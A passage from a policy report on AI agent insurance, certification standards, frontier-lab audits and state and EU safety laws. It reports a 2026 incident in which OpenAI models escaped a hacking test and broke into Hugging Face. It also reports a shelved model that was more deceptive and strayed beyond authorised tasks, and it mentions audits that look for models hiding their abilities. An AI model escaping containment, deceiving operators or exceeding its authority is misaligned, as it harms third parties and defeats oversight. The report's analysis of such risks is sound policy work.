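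Limits of $25-50 million would cover most of the ordinary mistakes a customer-service agent could make, but not a large class action or a failure that hit many customers at once. Insurers fear the widespread failure most. If a thousand insured companies run agents on the same model, one flaw in it could produce a thousand claims in the same week. Certifying each agent doesn't remove that risk, because all thousand could pass their tests and still share the flaw.

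Insurers also find it easier to cover a company that controls its own AI. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for firms that use a service such as ChatGPT. Most companies that buy an agent are in the second group, and they know the least about how the agent works.

### Are there enough losses to learn from?

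John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that insurers had seen "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to argue against exclusions, but its staff would see claims if there were many. A mid-2025 survey of 144 people at Lloyd's found that their views of AI risk were based mostly on opinion.

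American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% in the latest year covered by one count, and Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. Neither count separates agents from other AI, and lawsuits about training a model on copyrighted books don't help predict whether an agent will pay the wrong refund.

CSIS makes a similar mistake when it argues that AI losses are too varied to price. It groups the Air Canada award with the $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup using a faked video of its executives, treating both as cases of a system confidently generating false content. But Air Canada's chatbot made an error, while the software in the Arup case did what the criminals wanted. An insurer that separated errors, frauds and lawsuits would probably find each easier to price.

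Small agent failures should be common enough to study, since an agent that handles thousands of calls a day will sometimes give wrong answers or break its rules. AIUC-1 requires vendors to log what their agents do, but each company keeps its own logs and has little reason to share them. AIUC asked the FSB to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses. If companies pooled records classified this way, insurers could learn within a year or two which safeguards prevent wrong refunds, though they would still learn very little about rare disasters.

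### Which risks these demands leave out

Private requirements for AI agents match the losses that buyers and vendors expect to pay for. The AIUC-1 standard requires safeguards against leaks of personal data, leaks of one customer's data to another, invented answers, and actions beyond an agent's authority. It also requires outside testers to check answers and actions every quarter. The first insurance policy covers wrong answers and leaks.

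The standard is weaker on harm to strangers. Two of its 51 requirements deal with misuse of an agent for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both allow the vendor to "implement or document" guardrails, and neither requires a quarterly outside test. Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this part of the standard. A vendor that builds on another company's model could presumably just describe the safeguards that the model's developer claims. The vendor may have little power to do more, but then its certificate adds nothing to the developer's own assurances on these risks.

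Some safeguards for supervising agents are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review and giving users a way to stop or redirect the agent. Making these optional is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but a buyer of an agent that moves money should check whether the vendor chose them. AIUC also told the FSB that tests of agents should cover their interactions with one another. None of its own six requirements for outside testing mentions such interactions, though a vendor can add them to its list of risks.

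Buyers can't set terms for an AI agent that none of them has ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models, while taking a hacking test with their safety limits switched off, had escaped from the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it couldn't enforce any terms or demand a certificate. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million in computing power to strengthen defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

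### A forecast for the end of 2028

By the end of 2028, most large banks, insurers and hospital groups in the United States and Europe will probably (about a 70% chance) ask for an outside test of the agent itself when they buy one that can spend money or read customers' records. These buyers bear most of the loss if an agent fails, can choose among vendors, and already ask for SOC 2 reports, so adding the request is easy. Auditors already sell the tests, and bank supervisors are moving in the same direction. If the AICPA keeps to its timetable, its revised SOC 2 criteria would also bring questions about AI into ordinary reports during 2028.

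The chance that most of those buyers will name AIUC-1 in particular is much lower, perhaps one in four. Many will accept ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a SOC 2 report with added tests, or answers to their own questionnaire, and doubts about AIUC's four roles will put off some careful buyers.

The chance that most of them will also require the vendor to carry AI-specific insurance is lower still, about 15%. Kvist predicted in 2025 that cover for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, larger than cyber insurance. That looks far too high. Cyber insurance took about two decades to reach several billion dollars a year in American premiums, and AI insurers face the same obstacles that Schwarcz and Wolff described in cyber insurance, with fewer claims to learn from. A wave of expensive agent failures could change this quickly, as ransomware did in cyber insurance.

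## Who sets safety practice at the frontier AI developers?

Even large buyers have little power over frontier developers, serious losses are still rare, and outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies. Frontier development therefore lacks most of the four conditions that helped private checks work elsewhere. Yet the leading developers adopted several safety practices before any law required them.

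### What came first

The table shows where five practices originated. A safety framework is a company's published account of which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then add. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Practice | First clear adopter | What came first | What followed |
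|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Company choice, while governments were already asking about safety | Pledge by 16 companies, May 2024; California law, January 2026 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | OpenAI, for GPT-4, March 2023 | Company choice | White House pledge, July 2023; EU Code of Practice, July 2025; US executive order, June 2026 |
| Protection of model weights | None clear; seven companies made a joint pledge in July 2023 | Commercial secrecy, then a government request | EU duty, August 2025; California law, January 2026 |
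| Reporting serious incidents to a public authority | None clear | Statute | EU duty, August 2025; California, January 2026; New York and Illinois, January 2027 |
| Outside audit of safety claims | Anthropic, 2025 | Company choice, after legislators had proposed a requirement | Illinois law, July 2026; White House Accord, September 2026 |

No private buyer or insurer appears to have prompted any of the five. Usually one company moved first and governments then pressed the others to follow.

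Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, around the time British officials were asking developers for their safety policies. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments to publish frameworks too. The pledge led slower companies to publish, though not always on time. In February 2025 xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

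Companies can also weaken the frameworks they wrote. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when its safeguards lagged behind its models, arguing that a pause by one careful developer would leave less careful ones in the lead. That argument has some force, and it is also the usual argument for a rule that binds every developer.

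Outside testing began when OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources. British and American government institutes have since tested some models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry objections had delayed the stricter version, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Newsday notes that participation is voluntary. The government also kept its framework for the reviews confidential, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) protested.

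Developers had a commercial reason to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable trade secrets. They publicly promised to do so in their July 2023 pledge to the White House, and Anthropic's framework then tied the strength of protection to a model's abilities. But a developer's commercial interest may justify less protection than the public needs. The stricter security standard Anthropic activated in May 2025 was meant to stop most criminal groups but not the most capable state attackers.

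Incident reporting is the clearest case for statute. Companies sometimes published accounts of misuse or failures, but they chose which to publish and when, much as American firms did with data breaches before 2003.

For audits, the order of events is harder to interpret. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. In February 2025 an Illinois legislator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which had a similar requirement. Later that year the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first audits of its kind. Anthropic commissioned the review voluntarily, but legislators had already signalled that they might require outside audits.

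### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) largely turned existing practice into a legal duty. According to its opening findings, the major developers already published frameworks, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they approach ten subjects, including dangerous abilities, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from models that staff use internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model no later than its release. Google, by contrast, released an experimental version of Gemini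 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later.

SB 53 adds the most in areas where companies had promised the least. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects safety staff from retaliation when they report serious dangers to the authorities. Companies that broke their own frameworks used to risk only embarrassment, but they can now face a penalty.

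However, each company still writes its own standard, and can lower it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, just 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and only the attorney general can sue. A threshold based on computing power will miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power, though a state department must review the definition every year.

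California's law requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign government had copied its best model until somebody was hurt. The incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, might also fall outside the definition. A break-in that injured nobody would not count unless the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

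New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, which the developers pay for. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. This brought the act closer to California's law and removed most of its extra deterrent.

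Illinois went further than California and New York, which ask developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and calls it the first law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

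The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines internal controls, and lists any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report.

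These rules deal with the most blatant conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's tests. The audit also checks compliance with the law, which mostly requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the template that the three states share as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company's support for a law is a sign that the law places little burden on it. The company may also accept some burden in exchange for a single national rule, or want its rivals to bear the same burden.

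### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act reaches American developers because it applies to any general-purpose model on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

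The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in consultation with companies and civil society. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires outside evaluators as well as internal ones, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already judged safe. It also requires protection against insiders and non-state outside attackers. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The theft of weights counts as an incident even if nobody is injured.

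*Frontier AI Auditing* compares these rules with company policies across four kinds of risk. It rates the Code as fully covering misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while company policies and the laws of California and New York fully cover only information security. It finds weaker coverage in all of them for harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The Code therefore adds more on paper than the American laws do, but it is still unclear whether European officials will enforce it firmly, since their powers are only a few months old.

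### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The vice president spoke at the time of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

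*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

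The Accord's main addition is the outside auditor. Several signatories already had safety teams and frameworks, but none had to hire an outside auditor before 2028. The Accord moves that date up by a year and also covers companies, such as Nvidia, that had done less. The Illinois governor had signed SB 315 only 12 weeks earlier, so the companies promised the President something they would mostly have had to do anyway. Such early compliance makes it hard to credit either the pledge or the statute alone.

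Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the Accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if it were required, but the question is fair, since SOC 2 audits are done by licensed accountants whose work is peer reviewed. The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

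| Rule | Status | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Developer describes any it uses |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Developer describes any it uses |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
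| White House Accord | Voluntary | None among the dated commitments | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers SOC 2 reports and hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Anthropic was also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, in January 2025. A bank that sends customers' records to one of these companies can therefore learn how the company controls access to its data, handles software changes and responds to break-ins.

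Those documents mostly concern the systems behind commercial products, so a clean SOC 2 opinion may not cover the computers used to train the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company can defend its public service well while leaving its weight storage, training systems or internal code less protected. The paper reports that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

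A SOC 2 accountant does not test whether a model would help someone make a weapon or would deceive its operators. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, because the certifier checks that the company has a process for assessing AI risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Customers have so far asked for, and received, proof that their own data is safe, but they have much less reason to ask whether a model could harm other people.

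### What outside assessors can see

Auditors hired by the six companies will need far more access than most assessors have had. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which surveyed the field in December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. The developer could influence which tests were run and when, and what the public learned. Some published safety documents mentioned outside testers without naming them. Testers usually examined one version of a model at one point in time and rarely looked at the company's decisions, safety culture or controls.

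An accurate test of one model can still mislead, because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tested only the public version of OpenAI's models in July 2026 would have missed the ones that got out of the hacking test, because OpenAI had switched off their safety limits. Developers also change instructions, filters and tools after a test, which can alter what a model does.

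The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | Readiness, as the paper estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, limited internal documents, some interviews | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Deeper access to several systems, training and test logs, full safety documents, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 |
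| 3, high | Several years | Every model's internals, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At level 1 an auditor mostly accepts the company's account of its organisation. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for signs that a model is hiding its abilities, and checks whether staff follow the company's policies when making decisions. Audits at either level can catch mistakes but are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. Level 4 would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

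Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess models, and two work for the AI insurer AIUC, so some of them could profit from wider auditing. The paper's account of the gaps is still credible, because developers' own safety documents often show how little outside testers saw.

The Illinois audit resembles level 2, since its auditors can read unredacted documents and must assess internal controls. But the law does not require them to test a model, so the audit does not fit any level exactly. The Accord's deadlines do not specify a level, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for a few weeks of level 1 work, or even less.

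### The model that OpenAI shelved

A developer will sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

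No public account mentions a government order, and no American law gave an official the power to block the release. SB 53 may have had a small effect. If OpenAI's framework promised to withhold a model that failed these tests, releasing it would have violated SB 53, but the maximum penalty was $1 million.

Commercial pressure probably mattered more. Business customers pay for agents that follow instructions, so an agent that exceeds them is a defective product as well as a safety risk. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier, and another incident would have strengthened the case for stricter laws. The signing of the Accord is unlikely to have caused the decision, because the tests must have taken place before the report came out, which was the day before the companies signed.

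The public evidence isn't enough to separate these motives, but it does show that a leading developer will accept some loss to enforce its own standard, at least when the flaw would also trouble customers. The loss was limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether a developer enforces its standard on a model that pleases customers and endangers only other people.

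### A buyer that asked for fewer limits

Buyers do not always want more safeguards. In July 2025 the US defence department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from dealing with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defence Department, which it said contained comparable limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals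 court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The department argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Reasonable people can agree with the department about who should decide and still doubt that it should punish a supplier for refusing a contract.

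The government's dispute with Anthropic concerned limits on use rather than tests or audits, but it shows what a powerful buyer can do. Through FedRAMP, its approval scheme for cloud services, the government used its purchasing power to raise security. In this dispute, it used that power to loosen a supplier's restrictions. It could threaten Anthropic because other developers were ready to sell, whereas it could not easily replace Microsoft's email after the 2023 break-in. Competition among suppliers gives buyers power, and the effect on safety depends on what the buyers want.

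State law would not have helped Anthropic, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

### What cloud security predicts

An auditor who checks an AI developer against its own framework is doing much what accountants did for hosting companies under SAS 70, the predecessor of SOC 2. Hosting companies advertised those reports as proof of more than the auditors had examined. AI developers will probably do the same with their first audits, and pressure for common minimum criteria will follow.

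The cloud industry's record also suggests that companies will want one report that satisfies everyone, which fits OpenAI's support for a shared state template. The same record suggests that law will sustain demand for audits. Sarbanes-Oxley and the GDPR gave customers reasons to ask for audits that private bodies had designed, and SB 315 may do the same for the methods of groups such as METR.

SOC 2 is a poor precedent for frontier AI assurance. It spread because thousands of customers feared for their own data and could choose another vendor. A frontier developer's customers have few alternatives and would bear only a small part of the harm from stolen weights or a model that helps build a weapon. Cloud break-ins are also common enough for auditors to learn which controls fail, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

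Because there are so few developers, an audit firm would depend heavily on each client. A firm with three of the six signatories as clients would lose a third of that business if one left, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient. But a public body could inspect six companies far more easily than thousands of cloud vendors, and it could assign the six companies' auditors, as Gujarat's regulator did.

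All six companies will probably say by the end of January 2027 that they have hired an auditor (about an 80% chance), because the promise is public and easy to keep. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that most of them will have published an auditor's report that identifies a serious shortcoming by the end of 2027. Publication should become routine once the Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

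## Why do markets underprovide protection against catastrophic harm?

If a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon or black out a city, most of the victims would have no contract with its developer. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls this externality the main market failure in AI risk, since developers and their customers keep most of the benefits of stronger AI.

The gap can be very large. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average loss of $5 billion a year (0.5% of $1 trillion), so society should want it if it costs less than that. Suppose also that the developer has $50 billion in assets, its insurance pays at most $300 million, and 1% of the loss would fall on the developer's own customers.

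| Who is deciding | Most they can lose | What the precaution is worth to them each year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| The developer | $50 billion | $250 million |
| All its customers together | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Its insurer | $300 million | $1.5 million |

If the precaution cost $1 billion a year, it would be a bargain for society, but none of the private parties would pay for it. All of them together would offer only about $300 million.

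### Buyers pay for their own safety

A bank can protect itself from a careless AI customer-service agent by buying a better one, but switching to a rival doesn't protect it from a weapon that the careless developer's model helped to make, because that model stays on the market. If the hypothetical developer has 100,000 business customers, the precaution is worth about $500 a year to each, and a customer who pays extra for it mostly protects other people.

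Trout therefore expects competition to reduce some dangers and not others. Customers notice when an AI system presents false claims as fact, so the company that solves this problem will win business. But a rare disaster doesn't show up in a product trial. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question's examples also included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted it to have more priority, but fewer said "much more". These answers are opinions, and the difference may be partly due to the wording, but they fit the argument.

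Contracts can't close this gap in protection. A developer and its customers can negotiate who will pay for a mistake, as Weil and Arnold point out, but a developer can't bargain in advance with everyone it might harm.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

The law can make a developer pay strangers for harm, but only up to the value of its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of "judgment-proof" parties, which can't pay for all the harm they cause. In its simplest case, someone with $30,000 faces the same penalty for causing $100,000 of harm as for causing $30,000.

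The person therefore takes too little care and takes up dangerous activities too readily. For example, a power company might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose. Insurance also seems a poor purchase, since 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go toward harm that the person would never have had to pay for. For the hypothetical developer, the share would be 95%.

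Shavell also found that a firm's incentive to take precautions depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the precaution saves the invented developer $250 million a year. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it escapes liability and saves the full $500 million a year it would otherwise expect to lose.

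That advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to expect. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability if a criminal bypassed its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. So negligence law helps little in a young field with few accepted precautions.

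Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem at the frontier. Trout estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion judgment, while some start-ups would go bankrupt. The start-ups' finances have changed a lot since then. Anthropic, for example, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. But the hypothetical disaster would cost 50 times the $20 billion figure, which Trout chose because it is about the most that commercial insurance could pay for one company.

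A more serious criticism is that Shavell's model includes only a firm's current assets and leaves out the future profits it would lose in a bankruptcy. If investors valued the hypothetical developer at $500 billion, and it feared losing all of that, the precaution would be worth $2.5 billion a year to it. That is ten times the original figure but still only half of what the precaution is worth to society.

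### Insurers cap and exclude

According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, five times that amount, out of its own funds, and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

Insurers' limits would be far too low for a catastrophe even if developers bought all the cover available. Trout estimates that the largest combined insurance programmes for any company total at most $20 billion. The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out, is around $1.1 trillion, and one disaster like the invented one would use up nearly all of it. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that fully covered a disaster expected once in 100 years would therefore need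 close to $1 trillion in reserve, so it limits its cover instead.

Insurance policies also exclude whole kinds of disaster. Trout considers it all but certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Several of the disasters that most worry AI experts would fall under these exclusions. Insurers have also added newer exclusions for AI to ordinary business policies.

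### What insurers paid after three cyber disasters

Recent cyber disasters were far smaller than the hypothetical one, but they show how much of a widespread loss insurance covers in practice. The WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017. A month later, the NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, started in Ukraine and destroyed data at companies around the world. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers and grounded flights.

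| Event | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $50-60 million | Under 2% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Over $3 billion | Roughly a third |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft) | $5.4 billion | $540 million to $1.08 billion | 10-20% |

The 2017 figures come from *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* by Verisk, which collects loss data for insurers. The outage figures come from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it gains when companies worry about being underinsured. But Gorelick (2024) reported that the broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. CyberCube estimated a loss of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the whole cyber insurance market, potentially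 the worst in the market's 20 years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Parametrix blamed the gap in outage coverage on low limits and large retentions, the part of a loss that the customer agrees to bear. A large retention can be sensible. The average Fortune 500 company could absorb its $44 million loss, so an uninsured loss does not always mean that the market has failed.

About 85% of the insured loss from the NotPetya cyberattack fell on property policies that had not been written with cyberattacks in mind, according to Verisk. The drug maker Merck accounted for about $2 billion of the insured loss, of which only $250 million came from its cyber policy, according to Artemis, which covers the reinsurance market. The shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx had no cyber cover, according to Verisk's review of the year's losses.

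Some property insurers refused to cover losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that it was an act of war. Exclusions for "hostile or warlike action" date from the 1700s, but insurers had never before applied one to a cyber incident, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Merck sued to recover $1.4 billion in losses. In January 2022 a New Jersey court ruled that the exclusion applied only to armed warfare, according to the security company Tanium. Merck and the remaining insurers settled two years later.

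Merck's victory did less for later customers, because insurers rewrote the clause. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. In 2022 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that insurers were excluding both cyber warfare and infrastructure outages. It added that the federal terrorism insurance programme might not fill the gap, because it covers only attacks that officials certify as terrorism, and only violent or coercive attacks qualify.

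In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in the company's software updates and used it to spy on government agencies and businesses. Trout notes that the attack mattered greatly for national security and was largely uninsured. Stolen secrets rarely cause losses that anyone can claim from an insurer. Some of the worst harms AI could do, such as helping a government spy on its critics, might also cost insurers nothing, which would leave them no reason to prevent those harms.

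### Why pooling fails

Insurance depends on only a few customers having losses at the same time. The insurer needs enough money for a bad year, and with many policies whose losses are independent, a bad year is only slightly worse than an average one.

Suppose that an insurer has *n* similar policies and that the losses on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one customer's loss says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always rise and fall together. The spread (standard deviation) of the average loss, as a fraction of the spread on a single policy, is:

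√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ)

If an insurer sells 1,000 similar policies with independent losses, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is about 3% of the standard deviation for a single policy. If the correlation between losses is just 0.1, it is about 32%. The insurer then needs, very roughly, ten times as much money in reserve for each policy, and has to charge for it. Selling more policies doesn't help, because with a million of them the figure would still be about 32%.

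Fire insurers limit correlated losses by covering buildings in different cities, but this does little to limit losses from a failure in software that everyone uses. The CrowdStrike outage cost health care companies $1.94 billion, financial companies $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, which cites Parametrix. Insuring many industries would not have spread that risk. The same problem would arise if thousands of companies built agents on one flawed model, a risk that CSIS says no insurer has yet credibly priced.

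An insurer of frontier developers would also have too few customers. For six developers with independent risks, the formula gives 41%, worse than for 1,000 correlated policies. Their risks would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and a criminal can try one model after another. A single huge claim can also outweigh the rest. For example, two companies accounted for more than 80% of NotPetya's insured loss.

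### Rare disasters leave no record

If a hypothetical disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 82%. With a certain precaution, it is 90%. An insurer looking back over 20 years without a disaster could hardly tell whether the precaution had worked, so it would have no statistical reason to offer a discount for it.

Data on catastrophic losses is thin even for cyber risk. Verisk counted a dozen events in 20 years that cost at least $500 million each, and only WannaCry and NotPetya led to meaningful claims. With so little data, experts rely on hypothetical scenarios, and their estimates of what a severe cyber incident would cost the United States range from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, according to HSToday.

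Trout argues that insurers can cope with a danger they recognise even if they can't measure it, but fail badly when nobody has thought of the danger. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and got through Covid-19 fairly well. Property insurers lost heavily on business-interruption policies because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and courts rejected some of the exclusions they had relied on. Trout also blames the pandemic for cyber insurers' ransomware losses, though criminals had been turning to ransomware since 2018. Some possible AI disasters already appear in laws and companies' safety frameworks, so insurers could at least model those.

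Insurers judge whether they can cover a risk using a standard checklist of nine questions, the Berliner criteria. These include whether losses are random, how large the biggest could be, how often losses occur, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. In a 2025 Geneva Association assessment reported by CSIS, generative AI failed outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and unequal information. The summary of CSIS's paper lists five other criteria as strained, but its key judgments list six, which would leave none of the nine fully satisfied.

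CSIS considers unequal information the most basic market failure, and thinks the others would be easier to fix if insurers could see which models their customers run and how they control those models. That is plausible for losses such as wrong refunds and leaked records. For a catastrophe, the maximum possible loss matters more, because an insurer could know everything about a developer's models and still be unable to pay $1 trillion.

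### Research that helps rivals, and the race

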